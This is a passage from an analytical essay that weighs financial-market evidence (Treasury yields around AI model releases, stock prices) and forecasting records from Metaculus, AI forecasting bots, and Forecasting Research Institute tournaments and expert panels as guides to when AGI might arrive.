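No comparable data exist for extinction, and the nearest evidence concerns individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show what bond markets would do if everyone faced the same risk.

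### Yields around new AI models

If investors have views on AI, yields should move when investors learn something about it. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests this using major model releases by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. The paper tracks Treasury yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and repeats the analysis with 15 days on each side.

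Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi reran the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates gave an equally extreme result about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. A test with weaker assumptions about release dates gave 8% and 15%. The evidence for an overall fall is therefore only suggestive.

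The pattern is clearer when they separate good news about AI progress from bad. They did this by checking whether Metaculus's median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each release. Around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, yields fell by more, and random dates matched the result less than 1% of the time with the shorter window. Around the other 13, there was no significant change. (When MIT Sloan summarised an earlier version with 15 releases, it reported that bond prices had fallen. It was yields that fell, so prices rose.)

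Chow and colleagues' argument seems to predict the opposite. In the standard model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption or think an extreme outcome is less likely, either extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, to explain the fall in yields, the average release would have to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

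Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. Both totals are hard to believe. The first would wipe out most of the growth that rich countries normally expect. The second requires investors in late 2022 to have put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at 2.93% or more. By the Ramsey rule, that chance alone should have kept real rates well above the 1.6% that investors were accepting.

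Andrews and Farboodi have another reason to doubt that changing fears of extinction fully explain the changes in bond prices. At longer maturities, ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-linked ones. If traders had only changed their minds about whether money would be worthless in 2040, for example, the prices of both kinds of Treasuries repaying that year would have changed by the same proportion.

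The lack of a rise in yields after "bad" news is less puzzling. A median date for AGI slips later when nothing happens, so some of the 13 releases classed as disappointing may have been uninformative. Andrews and Farboodi found that another Metaculus forecast, of the chance of human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly on average even around those releases.

Later studies mostly find the same direction. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked only at the three days around each of 26 release dates up to September 2025. Four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over those days. The shorter window leaves less room for unrelated news, but the releases are nearly all the same ones, so this is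 not an independent replication. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* reports that long-term forward rates also tended to fall on 43 release days since January 2023.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Perhaps investors care about who profits from AI as well as how capable it is, though splitting a small sample again makes chance findings more likely.

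These studies measure how investors' views changed over a few days or weeks, not how likely investors think transformative AI is. A release can move yields even if every investor thinks transformative AI is very unlikely.

### Who would receive the gains?

The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one average person, but AI could make some investors rich and leave others worse off. Suppose a teacher expects AI to shrink her consumption by 1% a year, and an owner of AI shares expects his to grow by 10% a year. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the teacher would lend at a real rate of 0%, while the shareholder would want 11%. If the shareholder keeps all his money in shares and the teacher's pension fund buys the bonds, yields could fall even as economic growth speeds up.

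Andrews and Farboodi discuss a 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca that works roughly this way. They also consider another explanation, in which AI mostly enriches wealthy people, who save a large share of their gains and so push rates down.

Chow and colleagues think the importance of inequality is overstated. Richer investors have more influence on prices, so a wealthy minority that wanted to spend its future gains early could raise rates by itself. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. The economist Scott Sumner likewise finds the income assumptions implausible in models where rates fall.

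Inequality can also strengthen the original argument. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which households' wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control. Owning capital then brings a claim on that labour as well as the usual return, so loans have to offer higher interest to compete. One-year rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for wealth. Different assumptions about who gets the gains have led Maresca to opposite predictions.

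Growth might also not raise rates if it consists largely of new products. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone ten times richer has little use for ten times as much food, but might pay a lot for a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. If AI keeps inventing things like that, an extra dollar stays valuable and people still have reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept that in this case beneficial AI would not raise real rates, although the risk of extinction still would.

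### Could a trader profit from a mistake?

Even if the theory is right, bond yields reflect a forecast of AI only if investors with enough money trade on one. Chow and colleagues rely on the general tendency of market prices to reflect public information quickly. In one of their examples, after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, the economist Armen Alchian inferred from a 461% jump in lithium producers' shares that the bombs contained lithium. But that was a narrow question, and informed buyers could expect to profit within months. Many holders of long-term bonds are pension funds and banks that need safe assets to match their obligations or satisfy regulators, whatever they think about AI.

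A trader who thinks real rates are too low can sell borrowed bonds and buy them back after the price falls. The potential profit is large because a rise of 3 percentage points in yields would cut the price of a fund of long inflation-linked bonds by roughly 60%. Chow and colleagues estimate that such a rise would move about $1 trillion across the Treasury market.

The trade is hard to time because it pays only when other investors change their minds. Until then, the trader has to cover the interest on the borrowed bonds and any losses if yields fall. A fund manager who correctly expects transformative AI in 2035 could lose their clients by 2030. If AI kills everyone without warning, other investors won't change their minds in time for the trade to pay. Chow and colleagues answer that this requires a very sudden catastrophe. If several years of rapid growth or obvious danger came first, rates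 would probably rise while traders could still profit.

Bond yields are therefore better evidence against an expected boom than against an expected extinction. People who fear extinction could instead borrow now and spend the money, without having to persuade other investors. But few lenders will give an individual a large unsecured loan for twenty years, so such borrowing is unlikely to move the rate on government debt.

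A profit from betting against long-term bonds wouldn't prove that AI had pushed yields up. The rise in the 30-year real rate from 1.6% to 2.75% would have cut the price of long inflation-linked bonds by roughly a fifth. Anyone who bet against them at the end of 2022 because they expected transformative AI would have gained from that fall, before costs, even if AI had not caused it.

### Borrowing by companies and governments

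AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises the demand for savings whether or not the investment works out. Halperin thinks this is probably raising interest rates already, and mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Reuters columnist Mike Dolan also links the AI boom to rising yields, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. Investors could finance this in the hope of good profits without expecting anything like an industrial revolution.

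Government borrowing matters too, but it explains less of the recent rise in the natural rate of interest than many economists assumed. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in the rate around 52 pieces of federal budget news. Those changes accounted for about a fifth of the roughly 1.2-percentage-point rise since the rate's low in 2020 or 2021. The researchers could not explain most of the rest, so it is risky to credit the rise to AI just because the two happened together.

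*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests that good news about AI could also lower yields by raising expected tax revenue and making Treasuries safer. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases Andrews and Farboodi studied. Halperin adds that faster growth would raise tax revenue but also the interest rate on new debt, and the government refinances its debt about every six years on average.

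Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate, and has slightly raised his estimate of it because of higher productivity. Fed Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. The last productivity boom offers some support for Barr. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, looks back at the eight years from the mid-1990s when American output per hour grew by 3.6% a year, about twice its earlier pace. By that comparison, real rates in August 2026 were too low for investors to be expecting even a boom like that of the 1990s.

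### Why stock prices are harder to read

Interest rates may be easier to interpret as a forecast of transformative AI than the share prices of AI companies, because expected growth and extinction risk both raise interest rates but can push share prices in opposite directions. A high price for Nvidia might mean that investors expect useful AI, but a modest price could mean either that they expect little from AI or that they expect it to be powerful and fear the consequences.

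Even rapid, safe growth has an unclear effect on share prices, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. In a simple model, a share's price is its yearly dividend divided by the difference between the discount rate and the dividend growth rate. Suppose dividends grow as fast as the economy, and the discount rate is 6% plus θ times growth, where the 6% covers impatience and a premium for risk.

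| Aversion to uneven consumption (θ) | Price at 2% growth | Price at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 × dividend | 100 × dividend |
| 1 | 17 × dividend | 17 × dividend |
| 2 | 12.5 × dividend | 6 × dividend |

The same news multiplies the price by five, leaves it unchanged or halves it. Economists don't agree on which value of θ is right.

It is also hard to know which companies to look at. The developer of transformative AI might be private, or might not exist yet. Competition could pass most of the gains on to customers, and a government might take over a company that became too powerful. Someone who foresaw in 1900 that cars would change the world could still have lost money on carmakers.

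Sarma and colleagues nonetheless count investment in AI as useful evidence, because investors have their own money at stake. Their returns depend mostly on AI revenue, though, and a company can earn a fortune from code-writing software without transforming society. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed a lasting response to the 30 releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, whether Metaculus forecasters had treated the release as good news or bad.

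## Metaculus's record on AI questions that have resolved

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but Metaculus has run many smaller questions about AI, on subjects such as benchmark scores, computer hardware and new laws. About 150 of them had resolved by May 2023. The crowd did better than guessing, but only modestly on the yes-or-no questions. Few of the forecasts were made more than a year or two ahead, so they are a weak guide to how well the crowd can predict a date in the 2030s.

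Metaculus's newest results, from December 2026, show AI systems forecasting almost as well as its best human forecasters, but those results cover all topics and only a few months at a time. The last detailed audit of AI questions alone appears to date from June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out, so it can't show how well the crowd has forecast AI progress since.

### Benchmarks, hardware and paper counts

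That audit came from Open Philanthropy (2023), which had paid Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. They fell into four groups: AI benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

To look for bias, the auditor, Javier Prieto, checked where each answer fell within the crowd's forecast. If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, half the answers should be above the median, a quarter above the 75th percentile, and so on. The answers to all 69 questions together fitted this pattern, but opposite errors on different groups of questions had cancelled out. AI did better on benchmarks than the crowd expected, while hardware and paper counts grew more slowly than expected.

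This could mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto was wary of that reading. Some hardware questions were about a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is therefore the most relevant to AGI, and it suggests that the crowd's dates were too late. Prieto was about 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated benchmark progress, but did not assume the crowd would keep doing so, since forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

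The crowd was also overconfident when its median forecast was too high. With calibrated forecasts, an answer is four times as likely to fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. In the tournament, more answers fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th.

Overall accuracy was poor by Metaculus's standards. Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability close to the right answer. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numeric questions. About 70% of the forecasts beat one that spread its probability evenly over the question's range, and Prieto concluded that the crowd had narrowly beaten chance.

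A Metaculus employee objected to this in the comments on Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), the forum version of the audit, arguing that even a perfect forecast often scores worse than a flat one. For example, the total of two dice can be anything from 2 to 12, and a flat forecast gives each total a 1 in 11 chance. The correct forecast gives a higher chance only to totals from 5 to 9, which come up two times in three, so it beats the flat forecast only that often. By that standard 70% isn't bad. The employee also thought the comparison with the rest of the site unfair, because many of these AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on Metaculus.

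### Is 0.207 "near chance"?

A month before the audit, Metaculus published its own analysis of all its resolved AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numeric. Some of these questions were also in the tournament. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numeric questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
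| Forecast from ignorance | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The "Metaculus Prediction" is a second way of combining the same users' forecasts. It gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme, because averages of many opinions tend to be too cautious. The forecast from ignorance is 50% for a yes-or-no question and a flat distribution for a numeric one.

Metaculus was replying to a claim from that March that its AI forecasts were close to random. The critic had cited a score of 0.237 from the site's track-record page. Metaculus answered that this score covered only a small subset of its AI questions, and that its score across all of them, 0.207, was much better than the 0.33 that random probabilities would average.

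The staff also calculated that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect to score worse than 0.207 on questions with true chances between about 29% and 71%. They then simulated the 64 questions many times, assuming that the crowd's average forecast for each question was exactly right. In each simulation, they drew a random "yes" or "no" for each question with the forecast probability and scored the forecasts against those answers. The simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the real score was slightly disappointing but quite consistent with good calibration.

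This is a sound reply to the claim that the crowd was badly calibrated, but forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. The simulation assumes that the questions were as uncertain as the crowd thought, so it can't show whether the questions were hard or the crowd was ill-informed. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 on the same questions using the same users' forecasts, which is some evidence that the crowd's median left out useful information in those forecasts.

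The 0.25 benchmark is also rather easy to beat, because most Metaculus questions resolve "no". In the site's AI category, about 36.5% of yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes" by March 2023. Forecasting 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.232. Forecasters couldn't have known that exact share in advance, but forecasting 30% every time, roughly the share of "yes" answers across the whole site, would have scored 0.236. If the 64 questions were similar, the crowd beat both of these strategies by a little over 10%.

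The numeric forecasts look much better, with a score 44% below that of the flat forecast, which treats every value in a question's range as equally likely. Metaculus's staff found less than a 0.1% chance that luck could explain the difference. But a flat forecast is easy to beat. Question writers have to choose a range wide enough to include surprises, so anybody who extended last year's trend would probably do better. The analysis didn't include a trend line, so it doesn't show how much the crowd improved on one.

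### Accuracy a year or more ahead

All these scores mix early forecasts with late ones. Here are the Brier scores in 2023 for forecasts made at different times before the answer was known. The last two columns cover questions on every topic.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | All questions | Community, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 1,710 | 0.092 |
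| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 1,463 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 777 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 334 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 57 | 0.133 |
| 5 years | none | | | 8 | 0.278 |

The community's AI forecasts made a year ahead did slightly worse than always answering 50%, but 13 questions are too few to show that the crowd knows nothing about AI beyond the next few months. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave a 70% chance to one side of every question would have an expected score of 0.21. With 13 independent questions, this forecaster would still score 0.254 or worse about one time in six.

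The rows also contain different questions, because a question that was open for only three months has no forecast from a year before. The Metaculus Prediction appears to be better a year ahead (0.107) than a month ahead (0.142). Forecasters don't know less as the answer approaches, so this must come from the mix of questions or from luck. The community's apparent decline could have the same causes. Open Philanthropy found no clear difference in the tournament between questions with less than a year to run and those with about two years.

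The three-year row covers only one question, so the large gap between the community and the Metaculus Prediction is weak evidence that one forecasts better than the other. The community's Brier score of 0.292 means that it put 54% on the wrong answer, while the Metaculus Prediction put only about 8% on it.

The Metaculus community did worse on AI than on other subjects at every time horizon with more than one AI question. Even at the moment of resolution, when the answer has often already been reported, its AI score was more than twice its overall score (lower is better). AI questions may be harder. They may also have had more even odds than the site's other questions. Many of those ask about unlikely events, and a crowd can score well on them just by giving low probabilities.

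Across all topics, the site's calibration seems to have been good. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes the community's forecasts over five years as closely aligned with outcomes, and cites the fact that about half of the observed frequencies were inside a 90% band around perfect calibration. The paper probably mislabelled a 50% band, which is what Metaculus used in its own 2023 analysis and which should contain about half of the frequencies. A 90% band should contain about nine in ten, so half would be a bad result.

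The crowd's median date for general AI is about four years away, and its 75% date is about ten years away. As of 2023, no AI question had resolved five years after a forecast, and the eight questions on other topics that had done so had an average score worse than 0.25. AI questions from 2020 and 2021 are now old enough to provide five-year results, so a new audit could be far more useful than the earlier ones.

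Older predictions about AI itself are a poor substitute, because most people who made them neither defined the event carefully nor tracked whether their predictions came true. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who reviewed 95 such predictions and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed.

### Too soon or too late?

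The first check for bias in Metaculus's AI forecasts, in July 2021, suggested that the crowd expected AI progress too soon. It covered 41 resolved questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, at most a year ahead and typically about 11 weeks ahead. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but 11 did. If the crowd was calibrated and the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low was 2.5%. The real chance should be higher, because a slow period in AI research can make many questions resolve "no" together.

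Some questions resolved "no" for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. Some benchmark scores did not rise, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them. In another case, a system met the technical requirements, but the question also required its developers to submit the result to a journal, and they had not. The Atari game requirement in Metaculus's weak AGI question creates the same problem.

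Of the 41 questions that asked for a date, seven had resolved by July 2021, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. These questions seemed to show the opposite bias, but that may be because events that came early are overrepresented among the resolved ones. A question about an event expected around 2040 could only have resolved by 2021 if the event came very early, and questions whose events are running late are still open.

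*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that scoring only resolved questions can make even a perfect forecaster look bad. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster correctly gave each of 100 developments a 40% chance of happening by 2040. If the risk is steady, about 14 will have happened after six years. Those 14 questions will have resolved "yes", and the other 86 will still be open. Among the resolved questions, events given a 40% chance will have happened every time.

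Lehmann measured the effect on 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines later than August 2024, when he collected the data, but including them raised the share of "yes" answers by 1.5 percentage points for a given forecast. The distortion should be worse for AI timelines, since many of those questions have distant deadlines. Leaving out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if it has already resolved, corrects this. Metaculus's public track record also corrects for the problem.

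Date forecasts allow a better test, because each one implies a probability that the event has happened by any given day. As of July 2021, the crowd's forecasts implied at least a 25% chance of having resolved for 11 of the 41 date questions. About six to eight of those 11 should have resolved if the forecasts were right, but four had. So the forecast dates were, if anything, slightly too early, even though nearly all the questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecast.

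The crowd's clearest fault in 2021 was overconfidence. Only two of the answers to 16 numeric questions fell inside its interquartile ranges, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about one time in 500. The answers split evenly between faster and slower progress than the crowd expected, so a reader might reasonably treat the published range for general AI, March 2028 to October 2036, as too narrow on both sides.

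Since 2023, forecasters' errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Lehmann's bias can't explain much of this miss, because the deadline was only months away. But people who collect forecasting failures pick the memorable ones. A fair test would include every AI development that forecasters gave a 5% chance, most of which presumably didn't happen.

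Some experts told the blog that the missed forecasts may just be bad luck. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so dozens of misses might reflect a single mistake about the overall pace of progress between 2022 and 2026. Others suspect the method good forecasters normally use, which is to start from how often similar things have happened before and then adjust slightly. This method fails when nothing similar has happened before. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, may have done better.

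If the first group is right, the misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters, but the AGI date depends on the same overall pace, so any mistake about that pace that forecasters haven't yet corrected will affect it too. Subtracting a few years from the crowd's date as a correction would be just as risky as accepting the date as it stands, since the crowd has seen the same misses and has already moved its dates earlier in 2026.

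### AI systems as forecasters

Metaculus also runs tournaments in which AI systems (bots) forecast the same questions as its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their strong records. A typical bot searches the news, asks one or more language models for a probability several times, and combines the answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat the ten best bots by a tiny margin that season.

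| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

For an event that happens, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' probability and p is the Pros'. If the Pros forecast 50%, a score of −20 corresponds to a bot forecast of 41%, and a score of −0.26 corresponds to 49.9%. The Pros' leads in both 2026 seasons were small enough to be due to chance.

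Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions they shared, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the rest. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

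In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI bots would overtake the site's community by April 2026 and the Pros by the middle of 2027. The first date may have been slightly early. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own tests and outside research, found that bots were close to the community prediction but had not yet surpassed it.

The clearest victory for AI came in September 2026, when bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, likens such results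 to exhibition games rather than strict head-to-head contests.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer distinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. Half of the test consists of questions about data series such as share prices, where AI has a natural advantage because it can look up many numbers quickly. On the other half, which comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites, a system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median.

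The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

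Good Judgment's other complaint, which is more serious for anyone hoping to ask these systems about AGI, is that they can see the current market price on the market questions. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, were almost perfectly correlated with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the results of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. At least 442 had done worse than the price they saw, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

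An AI system that matches a good market price is useful, but there is no good market price for AGI. A system that relies on what it finds online would probably start from the Metaculus date or a thinly traded Kalshi contract. If it then gives a similar date, that shouldn't count as an independent forecast.

The AI systems also have no long-range record. The questions in the spring test resolved within about five months, and the Metaculus Cup lasts four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

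AI may let researchers test forecasts without waiting for events to happen. They could train a model only on text from before some past date and have it forecast the years that followed. Astral Codex Ten describes this experiment as ideal. Forecasting companies already do something similar over short periods, by giving their systems old snapshots of the news and scoring them on events that have since happened. This would be much harder over decades. A model trained only on text from before 1995, for example, would have far less training data than today's models, so a bad forecast of 2020 might show only that the model was weaker.

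## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the expert panel since 2025

Nobody has a long record of forecasting AI a decade or more ahead, so it would help to know whether people who do well on short-term questions deserve more trust on long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In June 2025 it started a separate project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members receive new questions about AI every month. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, about twenty years later than Metaculus's median for general AI.

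### Four AI results that surprised the forecasters

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 172 questions ranged from the price of green hydrogen in 2024 to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

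By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to four events that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
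|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The results also favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters'. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the other three results 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2 times. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply together, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four may reflect a single mistake about the overall pace of AI, and counted as one surprise they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

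A smaller contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, which covered AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, supports the same conclusion. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on tests such as MATH ended up at the far upper end of what experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while those of superforecasters from the company Hypermind were furthest off. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated the scores. These results are some reason to take Metaculus's earlier dates seriously, though predicting test scores a year ahead is very different from predicting when AGI will arrive.

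### Green technology and trend lines

The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

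So adjusting every forecast towards faster technological change would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse. One plausible reason is that a better language model can raise a test score overnight, whereas hydrogen plants take years to finance and build. The date of transformative AI may depend both on software and on slower-changing factories, laboratories and power stations.

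Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the resolved questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

However, the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities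 that change slowly.

This supports quoting a group's median AGI date rather than the date of whichever member seems most impressive. But a median only cancels errors that people make in different directions. Nearly everyone underestimated how well AI would do at the olympiad, so the median was also too low. Extending a trend line is no easy substitute, because there is no agreed measure with a known level for AGI. Forecasters can extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, but they then have to guess what length corresponds to AGI.

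### Does a good record justify trust in an AGI date?

The institute had hoped short-run accuracy would help identify whose long-run forecasts to believe. It ranked participants by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The most accurate forecasters in the tournament were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried than the others. Their records therefore give a reader no reason to become more or less worried, even if the reader accepts the common argument that a good record shows good judgement and that the same judgement should apply to AGI.

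The result doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless over long periods. A correlation shows whether people who are accurate in the short run give higher or lower long-run estimates, but not whether those estimates are closer to the truth. Suppose the right probability for some risk is 5%. The accurate forecasters all say 5%, while half of the inaccurate ones say 1% and the other half say 9%. The correlation between accuracy and the estimate is zero, although the accurate forecasters' estimates are much better. Until the right answer is known, nobody can tell this case apart from one in which the accurate forecasters have no advantage.

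The measure of skill was also noisy. It rested on 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, and noise pushes any real correlation towards zero. With 169 people, chance alone often produces a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the tournament could easily have missed a weak link. The tournament also compared accuracy with views on risk rather than with AGI dates, and someone can expect AGI in 2035 and still think it will be harmless.

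More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no", which both groups thought much more likely, would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 and so would barely help to choose between them.

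### The panel's date

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose its expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Twenty of them worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

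In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

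Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date therefore leaves out the futures in which the panel never agrees this century that AGI exists. Including them lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, when a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts the conditional probability at 62.5%. Both results are approximate because the calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all.

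### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

Metaculus's median for general AI is November 2030, so the real gap is about 27 years. The two tests differ a great deal. The panel's definition covers every desk job, from tax law to architecture, while Metaculus's tests leave out most of that work but require a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari. The panel's test also requires a commercial product, limits its cost and is met only when a majority of panelists agree. The disputes over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI suggest that agreement could take a while.

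Other forecasts by Metaculus users give a rough limit on how much the definition can explain. Superintelligence, as Metaculus defines it, covers all the work in the panel's definition. In the second half of 2026, users gave a 75% chance that weak AGI would arrive by November 2029, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within about 117 months. Each of these has a 25% chance of failing, so the chance that both come true is at least 50%. If both do, superintelligence arrives by August 2039, so the forecasts imply a median date no later than that.

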